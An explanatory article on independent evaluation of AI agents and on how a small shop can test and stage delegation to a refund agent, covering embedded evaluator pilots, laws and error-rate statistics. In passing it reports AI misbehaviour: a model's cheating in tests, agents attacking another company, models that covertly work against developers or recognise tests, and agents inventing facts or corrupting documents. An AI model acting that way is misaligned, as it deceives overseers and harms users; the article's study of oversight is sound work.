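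A small shop that can't afford an outside evaluator can still get much of the protection cheaply. The team can write down the number of cases, the settings and the marking rules before the test, and keep a record of every attempt. Those steps limit early stopping, generous marking and selective reporting, but they don't help with cases that the team never thought of. For those, the shop needs at least one person who didn't help to build the agent, such as an experienced member of the refunds staff, to spend a few days trying to make it fail in any way they choose.

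## How independent are the evaluators of AI agents today?

The companies that build the most capable models usually decide who tests them and on what terms. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, write that these companies largely control what evaluators assess, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret the results. The terms depend on which of five arrangements the evaluator works under:

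| Evaluator | Who chooses the cases | Who pays | Access | Time | Who publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A separate team inside the developer | The team and its managers | The developer | Potentially everything | Usually until launch | The developer |
| An outside body that the developer invites or hires | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The developer or the evaluator's donors | The model before release, often with few internal details | Days or weeks | Depends on the contract |
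| Outsiders embedded in the developer | The evaluator, within an agreed scope | The developer, the evaluator or both | Selected internal models, records and staff | Six weeks to four months in current pilots | The evaluator, after the developer has requested cuts |
| A government institute | The institute | Taxpayers | Whatever developers agree to give | Varies | The institute |
| Researchers with public access | The researchers | Universities, grants or the researchers | What any customer can use | No fixed limit | The researchers |

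A developer's own team can see the most, but the public learns only what the developer releases. NPR reports that the summaries developers publish with new models can give little detail about how they got their results.

Researchers with public access have the most freedom. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, could choose their own benchmarks and publish how each company's models performed. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues in Cadena 3's *Evaluadores de IA embebidos* that trust in a result depends partly on whether others can reproduce it, which is easier when a model's weights are public. But these researchers can't examine an unreleased model or find out whether a developer withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues therefore consider such work valuable but insufficient. Outsiders who want greater access usually have to accept more of the developer's terms.

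### Four days to test a new model

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, evaluated OpenAI's Astra before its public release. OpenAI agreed to give it five business days. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and then got only four days, according to its disclosure, as described by NPR. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

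The short deadline makes a clean result weaker evidence that the model has no serious weakness. Suppose an evaluator with 20 days would have an 80% chance of finding a serious weakness if one exists, and each day offers the same chance of finding one that earlier days missed. With four days, the evaluator would have only a 28% chance. An observer who initially put the probability of a serious weakness at 50% should lower it to 17% if a 20-day search finds nothing, but only to 42% if a four-day search finds nothing. The real difference could be smaller if evaluators find the obvious weaknesses first, or larger if they lose a day setting up.

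A short testing period probably limits repeated runs the least, because an evaluator can do many runs at once on more computers. Writing new cases and investigating odd results take people's time, so a rushed evaluator may reuse cases that the developer has already seen.

Other evaluators face similar limits. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice to test a model before release. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access, information and time. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, even the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) lacks the time and access for rigorous testing.

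An evaluator can also depend on a developer without receiving a fee. METR doesn't accept payment from AI companies or their employees, but it gets access to unreleased models and free use of computing power. It said in one report that receiving these benefits "incentivize[s] a cordial relationship with AI companies". It also shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project had close personal relationships with such staff. METR disclosed these ties, so readers can take them into account. The ties didn't stop METR from publishing its findings about GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating.

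### Writing the cases but not running them

A government institute doesn't need a developer's money, but it may still depend on others to run its tests. In 2025, Kenya's AI Safety Institute joined an international exercise, led by Singapore and the United Kingdom, to test AI agents. Its researchers wrote new tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any of the models (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

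An evaluator in that position can't repeat a case that gives a strange result or check that its partners have reported every run. A consultant who writes test cases about refunds but lets the agent's seller run them has the same problem.

Adan and colleagues also studied twelve African evaluation projects. Evaluators who designed a test but didn't control the computing power, data, funding or model access it needed never achieved more than partial independence. This is partly a result of the researchers' definitions, which count being able to run and repeat a test as part of independence. The distinction is still useful to a buyer, because an outsider may have written the test cases without running them or having any say over whether bad results were left out.

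### Evaluators inside the developer

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced the first such arrangement, with Accenture, a large consulting company. Anthropic promises the evaluators access comparable to an employee's, including watching models during training and speaking directly to staff. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

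According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, although Anthropic thinks the money should eventually come from governments or a pooled fund. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic, under which it promotes the use of Anthropic's tools in companies. NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict of interest.

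On the day of the announcement, more than 100 researchers and other signatories published AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want embedded evaluators to have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and do no other significant business with AI developers. Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools is hard to reconcile with the last condition. The signatories also want each developer to use several evaluators and let them say where they disagree. Anthropic plans to add other evaluators, and ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that the Accenture deal isn't exclusive.

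OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November 2026, names the four smaller organisations the company chose: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their different jobs. Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own tests of whether models behave as intended. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish findings.

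Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of the terms an evaluator works under. Transluce's staff have six weeks, starting in early December, to assess a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and many transcripts from earlier training and tests, and can run some evaluations of their own. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI supplies the computing power, equipment and desks. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for cuts to the report. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

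Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI and may publicly explain the limits of their work. Their access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. OpenAI can withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

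OpenAI gives its embedded evaluators less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four organisations seem free to talk to employees, and that none can read internal Slack messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to talk to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

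In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots don't fulfil Altman's pledge of employee-level access. Transluce likewise says that its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

### Deeper access against the risk of capture

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a model's final version could not have caught problems such as the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development. A model may do harm inside the company long before its release, and the risk may depend as much on the company's monitoring as on the model. Apollo also objects that models may recognise final tests. An embedded evaluator can read records of a model's ordinary work, during which the model had less reason to suspect a test.

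OpenAI's restrictions on publication weaken this case. Embedding should reveal problems in models that outsiders can't see, but Transluce isn't allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI keeps internal. An oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report, so people outside the company's management will know about such problems, but customers won't.

Evaluators may also become reluctant to criticise a company they work in. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that many evaluators already share social networks and ways of thinking about AI risk with developers' employees. Evaluators may also think about whether they will be invited back, even if the developer makes no threats. Transluce takes no fee, but it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, for which it will need OpenAI's cooperation.

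These are reasons to watch for capture, not evidence that it has happened, and the pilots are too new to settle the question. The record of refused requests will be one useful sign, because if OpenAI refuses Transluce something important, readers can see what is missing and discount the conclusions. Another will be whether an evaluator publishes a finding that delays a release or forces a change.

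Even full access would not guarantee a good test, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An evaluator who has read a developer's test reports may still not know how the model handles a case the developer never considered. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators instead try to disprove specific safety claims and publicly report the results.

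### Safeguards that researchers propose

Brundage and colleagues suggest four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much an audit relies on the company's word. They consider the first level the peak of current practice. At that level, auditors depend heavily on information from the company and mainly judge particular systems. At the second, auditors see more private information and examine the company as a whole. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the third or fourth level.

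They would also require auditors to disclose financial ties, and people to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor. OpenAI's protocols for its pilots have sections on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so some of these ideas are already in use in some form.

Kalkar and colleagues want a common fund to pay evaluators, so that a company can't reward a favourable verdict with more work. Before testing, the evaluator would record its question, its methods and the evidence it needs, and an arbitrator would settle disputes about access. The evaluator could also return a verdict of "insufficient evidence", which would stop a company from passing by withholding records.

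Several contributors to both papers work for organisations that evaluate AI, so they may overestimate how much outside evaluation is needed. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system of outside evaluation might protect AI companies more than the public. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

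### What the pledges and laws require

In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an outside evaluator. California passed two laws on evaluators that month, and Illinois had passed one in July. The European Union already had a code of practice for general-purpose models.

| Measure | Main requirement | What it specifies about the evaluator or the test |
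|---|---|---|
| White House accord | The signatories work with an outside auditor or evaluator | The outsider is independent and assesses safety practices |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers have an annual outside audit from 2028 | Auditors are competent and financially independent of frontier companies |
| California SB 813 | None for developers. Evaluators can apply for a state designation | Applicants show expertise, independence and documented methods |
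| California AB 1405 | AI auditors register with the state by 2029 | No particular type of system or risk |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators get "appropriate" access | No definition of "appropriate" |

Kalkar and colleagues' summaries of the state laws include no requirement for repeated runs or unseen cases. NPR's account of the voluntary accord doesn't mention either. Charnock and colleagues criticise the European code for leaving access undefined, and NPR notes that the EU's AI Act recommends outside evaluators but doesn't require them.

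As described, the measures mostly cover who the outside evaluator is and what they may see. An evaluator could apparently satisfy them by running each of the developer's own cases once. Regulators may add detail later. Under SB 813, for example, California could refuse to designate an evaluator whose documented methods leave out repeated trials or new cases, but no developer has to use a designated evaluator.

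The promise of employee-like access doesn't by itself require repeated runs or unseen cases either, but it gives evaluators a chance to insist on them. Transluce's permission to run some of its own evaluations is more useful for this than working on site.

The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require the largest developers to have an outside assessment every six months. Like the Illinois law, it is about catastrophic risks.

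### What a company buying an agent can do

Hardly any of these arrangements cover the refund shop, because it is not a frontier developer. An audit of whether a model could help someone build a weapon won't show how the shop's agent handles a refund request for a cracked kettle. Connecticut's pilot scheme is more relevant because it lets the state approve up to five organisations to assess AI systems rather than the underlying models, but taking part is voluntary.

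Kalkar and colleagues don't think every system needs an outside evaluator. They would decide by its use, so that a model which screens job applicants might need one while the same model drafting emails might not. For most refunds, the shop can probably rely on an internal tester if it settles the same matters that developers and evaluators negotiate:

- **Cases:** a member of the refunds staff who didn't help prepare the agent writes them and keeps them from both the team and the seller.
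- **Pay:** neither the tester's pay nor their manager's depends on the launch.
- **Access:** the tester runs the agent from the shop's own account, with its real tools and settings, and keeps every transcript.
- **Time:** the owner agrees the number of days before the test, and a late delivery from the seller moves the launch date.
- **Publication:** the tester sends the full results to the owner before the team can comment on them.

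This need not cost much. At the earlier prices of £10 a case and 20p a run, the 299 clean cases that rule out a 1% failure rate would cost about £3,050. If the agent runs on the seller's servers, the shop should use them only once. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announce a Google DeepMind trial that uses cryptographically secure environments to protect private benchmarks in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. Such technology might eventually let testers keep their cases secret from the developer whose model they are testing, but a small shop can't count on it yet.

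An employee may still hesitate to fail a project that the owner likes. The shop could reduce this pressure by swapping testers with a similar business, or by joining with other shops to hire one evaluator for a fixed fee. A shared evaluator could also reuse some cases across the shops, although once a case reaches a seller, it may no longer be secret from other shops that buy from that seller.

Before it signs the purchase contract, when it has the most bargaining power, the shop should secure the right to test the agent itself, keep the transcripts, share the results and be told about any change to the model or harness. Michigan's unemployment agency shows the risk of depending on an outside supplier for data about an automated system. Kalkar and colleagues cite research which found that the agency failed to give state auditors credible, complete and timely records when they asked.

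A seller may offer an independent report instead of such rights. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the system and conditions examined, so the shop should check which version of the agent the evaluator tested, with which tools and on what kind of request. A good report on the same model in an airline's booking service would give the shop little reason to skip its own test.

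## How much responsibility does the evidence justify?

Suppose the shop hires an outside tester, who gives the refund agent 299 new requests and reports how many it got wrong. The owner must then decide which requests the agent may settle without approval. That decision depends on how much a mistake costs as well as how often the agent makes one.

### Comparing errors with reviews

It is worth letting the agent decide alone when

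e × L < R,

where e is the probability that its decision is wrong, L is what a wrong decision costs, and R is the cost of having a person review it. If a review costs £4 of staff time and a wrong refund costs £400, e has to be below 4/400, or 1%. With 1,000 requests a week, reviewing everything costs £4,000. An agent with a 1% error rate would make ten mistakes costing £4,000 in total, so the shop would gain nothing by delegating. At 0.3%, the mistakes would cost £1,200 and the shop would save £2,800.

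This rule assumes that the reviewer catches every mistake. A reviewer who catches nine in ten prevents 90% of the loss, so the limit on e rises to 4/(0.9 × 400), or 1.1%. If the reviewer catches half, the limit rises to 2%. A poor reviewer is therefore a reason to delegate more or to find a better reviewer.

The error rate should cover only the requests the agent decides itself, because a request it needlessly passes to staff costs £4, not £400. If the agent passes on a fifth of requests, the tester needs about 374 cases to see it decide 299.

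### Can the agent apply the rule itself?

The owner could let the agent settle the requests it is sure about and send the rest for review. The agent would have to estimate its chance of being right and act only when that estimate is at least 1 − R/L, which is 99% for the refunds. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, prove that this threshold gives the lowest expected cost if the agent's estimates are accurate. If the agent overestimates its chances by five percentage points, it will act even when its true chance is as low as 94%, where it risks an average loss of £24 to save a £4 review.

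The researchers tested eight models on records of human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a hotel guest cancelled. Each model made a prediction, usually with a hint about how accurate such predictions are, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, which was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. A model's size didn't predict how cautious it was. None of these thresholds was wrong, because the researchers hadn't told the models how serious an error would be. But a shop that switched between the two models would greatly change how readily its agent escalated, without changing any instructions.

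When the researchers left out the hint, most models overestimated their accuracy. The models' average estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual average accuracy was between 75% and 80%.

The researchers also told two models that an error was four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its chance of being right is below 75%. This alone raised the share of correct choices by Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, only from 62% to 64%. When it could also reason at length, it reached 79%. With both changes, GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87%.

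After training on worked examples of the calculation, Qwen3.5-9B made the right choice almost 100% of the time, even on a set of film ratings left out of the training. But the prompt still stated how accurate the prediction was likely to be. Without that figure, the model made one up, and its choices were right only about 84% of the time, or 48% to 68% at the four-to-one cost ratio. The training had taught the model to do the arithmetic but not to estimate how likely it was to be right.

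Nobody can tell the refund agent how likely it is to be right about a particular kettle. The study also used only yes-or-no predictions and trained the model on cost ratios up to 50, while the refund ratio is 100. The owner should therefore base the limits on test results for each type of request, and treat the agent's caution as an extra safeguard.

### From test results to a limit

If the agent gets all 299 cases right, the shop can claim with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1%, as the zero-failure formula showed. That is low enough to delegate refunds where a mistake costs up to £400. The same formula gives the number of clean cases for other costs:

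| Cost of an error | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| £20 | 20% | 14 |
| £50 | 8% | 36 |
| £150 | 2.7% | 111 |
| £400 | 1% | 299 |
| £1,000 | 0.4% | 748 |

A shop needs roughly 3 × L/R clean cases, so it needs about ten times as many to delegate decisions that are ten times as costly.

If the agent makes three mistakes, its observed error rate equals the break-even rate of 1%, but its true rate could plausibly be as high as about 2.6%. At that rate, delegation is worthwhile only where an error costs less than about £150.

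This is a cautious way to decide, because the true rate is probably lower than 2.6%. An owner who initially thought every error rate equally likely should now expect a rate of about 1.3%. That rate would justify delegating refunds where an error costs up to £300. Between £150 and £300, the decision depends on how much the owner minds being wrong. Above £300, keeping the review is the better choice by either method.

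If 950 of the 1,000 weekly requests fall below a limit of £150, staff have only 50 left to review, which costs £200 a week instead of £4,000. The owner should base the limit on the cost of an error, which may be more than the refund, because a customer whom the agent wrongly refuses £40 may never shop there again.

The limit also depends on the agent being no worse at small refunds than at refunds in general. If 200 of the 299 cases were small and all three mistakes were among them, the error rate for small refunds could be as high as 3.8%, and the limit should fall to about £100. If all three mistakes were on large refunds, the shop should count the 200 small cases as a clean test only if it chose the groups before the test, because almost any set of results contains some group without failures. Otherwise, it should check the small refunds again with new cases.

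### Errors too costly to average

Pan and colleagues express risk as the probability of a violation multiplied by its average severity, and warn that an agent's failures are often mostly harmless but occasionally catastrophic. Suppose the refund agent accepts a forged bulk return once in every 20,000 decisions, losing £40,000 each time. This adds an average of only £2 to the cost of each decision, so delegation could still look worthwhile, but a single loss could close a small shop.

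The tester would have about a 1.5% chance of seeing this mistake in 299 cases. Ruling out such a rate would take about 60,000 cases without the mistake, more than the shop receives in a year. The shop therefore needs a separate limit for severe errors, such as a cap in the payment software on each refund and on the agent's daily total.

### Putting the results in one record

An error rate from new cases is only part of the evidence. Before a system gets more autonomy, Pan and colleagues recommend writing a "reliability case", a document that sets out its intended function, its operating conditions, what counts as a failure, the measurements, the monitoring, and the limits of the evidence. The shop can enter its other test results in the same document and decide what each one means for delegation:

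| Test | A result that should block delegation | A result that should narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| New cases | Too many errors even for the cheapest refunds | Too many errors only for costly refunds |
| Repeated runs | Payment to a stranger in any run | Mixed decisions on late damage |
| Unfamiliar cases | Invented facts whenever information is missing | Poor decisions on recalled products |
| Matched pairs | Approval whether or not the identity check succeeds | Ignoring the order date, but only for gifts |
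| Independent challenge | A trick that works on any request | A trick that works only with vouchers |

The shop can stop delegating the affected requests if it can recognise them without relying on the agent. For example, its order system records which purchases involved a voucher, so the shop can send requests about them to staff. This doesn't work if any customer can use the trick or if the agent makes up missing information. In those cases, the team has to fix the fault or block the harmful action in software, and the tester has to run new cases.

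The owner shouldn't combine these results into one score, because a good result in one test doesn't make up for a dangerous result in another. In *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, Song (2026) uses invented figures to show how an average can hide a dangerous result. A new version of an agent that approves product reviews scores 93.5% overall, up from 91.0%, but publishes three reviews that contain customers' personal data.

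A missing test result should also limit delegation. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a scheme in which an agent can't gain authority from evidence that is insufficient, out of date, contradicted or about something else. Evidence that an agent is good at analysis doesn't count as evidence that it can act alone. This distinction matters because ten models asked permission less often when they had working tools.

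### Published release rules

Song's rule is to run each case three to five times and count it as passed only if every run succeeds. The agent must pass every case about safety, authority and when to hold back, and a lower share of ordinary cases, such as 95%. Song also tracks how often the agent holds back unnecessarily, so that it can't pass by escalating everything.

Requiring every run to succeed is sensible for forbidden actions, but passing is weak evidence when there are few cases. Five successes in five runs of one case rule out only failure rates above 45% on that case. An agent that leaks personal data in one run out of a hundred would have a 37% chance of passing 20 such cases, each run five times. The rule should therefore be applied to many cases, and Song accepts that the 95% threshold gives only a rough indication when the set is small.

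*How to Dogfood Your AI Chat Agent* (2026) describes a looser rule for a chat assistant. Three sets of tests each produce a verdict of promote, hold or roll back, and a pass rate below 60% on any set blocks the release. The new version goes out only if all three verdicts are "promote". So far only the first set gates releases automatically, while people weigh the results of the other two.

Neither threshold would suit every refund. An agent that just met Song's 95% threshold could be wrong 5% of the time, which is acceptable only where an error costs less than £80. At a 60% pass rate, the limit would be £10. An owner who knows the cost of an error and of a review can calculate their own threshold.

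### Longer tasks than the test contained

An agent that handles single refunds well may do badly at longer work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten models on 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing. Each model was run three times on each task in each of two harnesses, which produced 23,392 completed runs. With the simpler harness, the average success rate was 76.3% on tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 52.1% on tasks that take two hours or more.

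The decline depended on the kind of work. On a score that gives partial credit, software work fell from 0.90 to 0.44, while document processing fell from 0.74 to 0.71. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need four to eight tool calls, compared with 15 to 25 for software work of the same length. The shop should therefore measure a task's length by the number of steps the agent takes.

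Results on short tasks were also a poor guide to which model to use for long ones. GLM-4.5 Air had the highest success rate on the shortest tasks, at 94.9%, although its lead was within the margin of error. On the longest tasks it scored 66.7%, while the three models ranked just below it on the shortest tasks scored between 79.8% and 82.8%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of length, because the long tasks were different tasks and may have been harder in other ways. The researchers also stopped runs that exceeded limits on steps or text, which may have caused some of the failures. But *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that within individual long tasks, the average accuracy of each step fell from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last third, and that agents rarely recovered after their first error.

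Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 99% of the time and a refund takes four steps. If its errors are independent, it will complete 96% of refunds without a mistake, but only 74% of disputes that take thirty steps. If one mistake makes the next more likely, the agent may do much worse after its first mistake.

### Small errors that build up in documents

The shop may later want the agent to maintain its returns ledger, which involves editing the same file repeatedly. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested this kind of work with documents from 52 professional fields. The researchers asked 19 models to make a substantial change and then reverse it, for example by splitting an accounting ledger into one file per expense category and then merging the files. If a model makes no mistakes, the final document matches the original, so the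 researchers could compare the two instead of writing correct answers.

After ten such round trips, or 20 edits, the three best models had lost or corrupted an average of 25% of the content. Early results could be misleading, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 had preserved nearly the same share of the content after two edits (91.5% and 91.1%) but 48.3% and 64.1% after 20. Document length also had a larger effect after more edits. Each extra 1,000 tokens reduced the share that GPT-5.4 preserved by about 0.7 percentage points after two edits and 3.6 after 20.

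About 80% of the damage came from round trips that lost at least ten points, while many others were almost perfect. A manager who checks a few edits may therefore see nothing wrong. GPT-5.4 had made one of these large errors in only 14% of its runs by the second edit, but in 55% by the twentieth.

Four of the models did worse, by six points on average, when given tools to read and write files and run code. The harness was basic, though, and a better one might help. Python code was the main exception to the decline, since 17 of the 19 models preserved it almost perfectly.

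Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* later clarified that the benchmark is a stress test with little human checking between steps. It doesn't measure a model's overall capability or whether users get what they need. The note adds that commercial systems can reduce the damage with checks and specialised tools, so it would be wrong to conclude from the benchmark that agents will ruin a quarter of every document. But the note gives no figures for how much such checks help, so a shop that relies on them should test them on its own ledger, over as many edits as it plans to delegate.

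The same caution applies to larger refunds and new tools. If the test contained no refunds above £150, it gives little evidence about a claim for £900, which may attract more skilful fraud. If the agent could only look up orders and issue refunds, the results don't cover a new tool that changes a customer's address. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats higher limits, wider access and fewer approvals as increases in authority that each need their own evidence.

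### Widening delegation in stages

The shop can begin by having the agent draft decisions for staff to approve, then let it settle refunds of up to £20 and raise the limit as the evidence grows. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* supports this approach. It says that success in simulation may justify small, closely monitored and preferably reversible actions in real use, and that an agent may need to lose authority faster than it gains it.

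Two other proposals tie each stage to a particular kind of work. *The Digital Apprentice* (2026) promotes an agent one skill at a time, based on the share of its outputs that people had to correct in separate blocks of consecutive work. *Soei* (2026) sets five levels for coding agents, from suggesting code to deploying it unattended, and automatically demotes an agent if its results get worse in repeated tests or live use. The refund agent might likewise settle ordinary returns alone while still drafting decisions about late damage.

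*The Digital Apprentice* warns that a low correction rate may mean only that staff have stopped checking. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes how people who get too many approval requests start approving them by reflex. It suggests sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone can undo them, so that people see only those that need attention. The shop can also slip known mistakes into the drafts. If staff catch 18 out of 20, the owner has a rough estimate of how far to trust the correction rate.

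### Retesting after a change

Because test results apply only to the version tested, Song treats a new model from the provider as a new release, even if the shop didn't ask for it and its own software stays the same. Every release has a record of the exact model, instructions, tools and policies, so the company can go back to the previous version. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends rerunning past incidents, known attacks and invented edge cases after every change to the model, its memory rules or its tools.

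To compare two versions, the shop can use McNemar's test, which Song recommends. It runs both versions on the same cases and looks only at those where the results differ. Suppose the new version fails 12 cases that the old one passed and passes 3 that the old one failed. If the versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen only 3.5% of the time.

Old cases can show whether a change has brought back an old mistake. They can't renew the claim of a 1% error rate, because they are probably practised examples by then. The shop needs 299 new cases to renew that claim. Repeating the whole test after correcting a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting would be excessive, and Pan and colleagues ask only for retests of the parts that a change affects. But the effects of a new model are hard to predict, so a change of model calls for the full test.

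### Checking live decisions and withdrawing authority

The shop's customers may change even if the shop does nothing differently. Once the agent is deciding alone, staff can review 50 of its decisions, chosen at random, each week for £200. The sample should include refusals as well as payments.

The owner should decide in advance what would end the delegation. One payment to a stranger might be enough to end it at once. For ordinary mistakes, the rule might be to restore full review if staff find two or more in a week's sample. If the agent's error rate is 0.5%, this rule will cause a false alarm about once every nine months. If the rate rises to 5%, the rule has a 72% chance of catching the problem in the first week. A false alarm means some extra reviews for the shop, but that is usually better than leaving a faulty agent in charge.

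A large change shows up quickly in small weekly samples, but confirming a low error rate takes longer. At 50 decisions a week, the shop needs six weeks without a mistake to support the 1% claim again, and the agent must stay the same throughout.

### Why not just try it?

The owner may argue that a small trial with real customers would teach the shop more than any test, and for small refunds this is often right. Real customers supply the right mix of requests, and the agent can't mistake the trial for a test. The trial may also be cheaper. Suppose the agent settles 300 requests and gets 10% of them wrong, and each mistake costs £20. The mistakes cost £600 and checking every decision afterwards costs £1,200, a total of £1,800. At the earlier prices, 299 new test cases would cost about £3,050.

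The argument works if mistakes are small, staff find them quickly and the shop can put them right. Wrongly paying a customer £20 does the shop little harm, and staff can apologise to a customer who was wrongly refused and pay them the next day. The argument fails for the £40,000 forgery, which probably wouldn't appear in a short trial and would be ruinous if it did. A trial of £20 refunds would also give little evidence about £900 ones. The shop also needs software limits that keep the trial small. Jason Lemkin didn't have such limits when he tried out Replit.

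The shop can learn much of what a live trial would teach, without the risk, by having the agent draft decisions on real requests for staff to approve. Pan and colleagues would limit early use to work that a person confirms, and would keep irreversible actions under control until the safeguards have worked in practice. But the shop can't learn from drafts how customers will respond when the agent decides alone, including whether fraudsters will learn which claims it approves. To find out, it has to let the agent make some decisions without staff approval, and it can start with the £20 refunds once the agent has passed the tests for severe errors.
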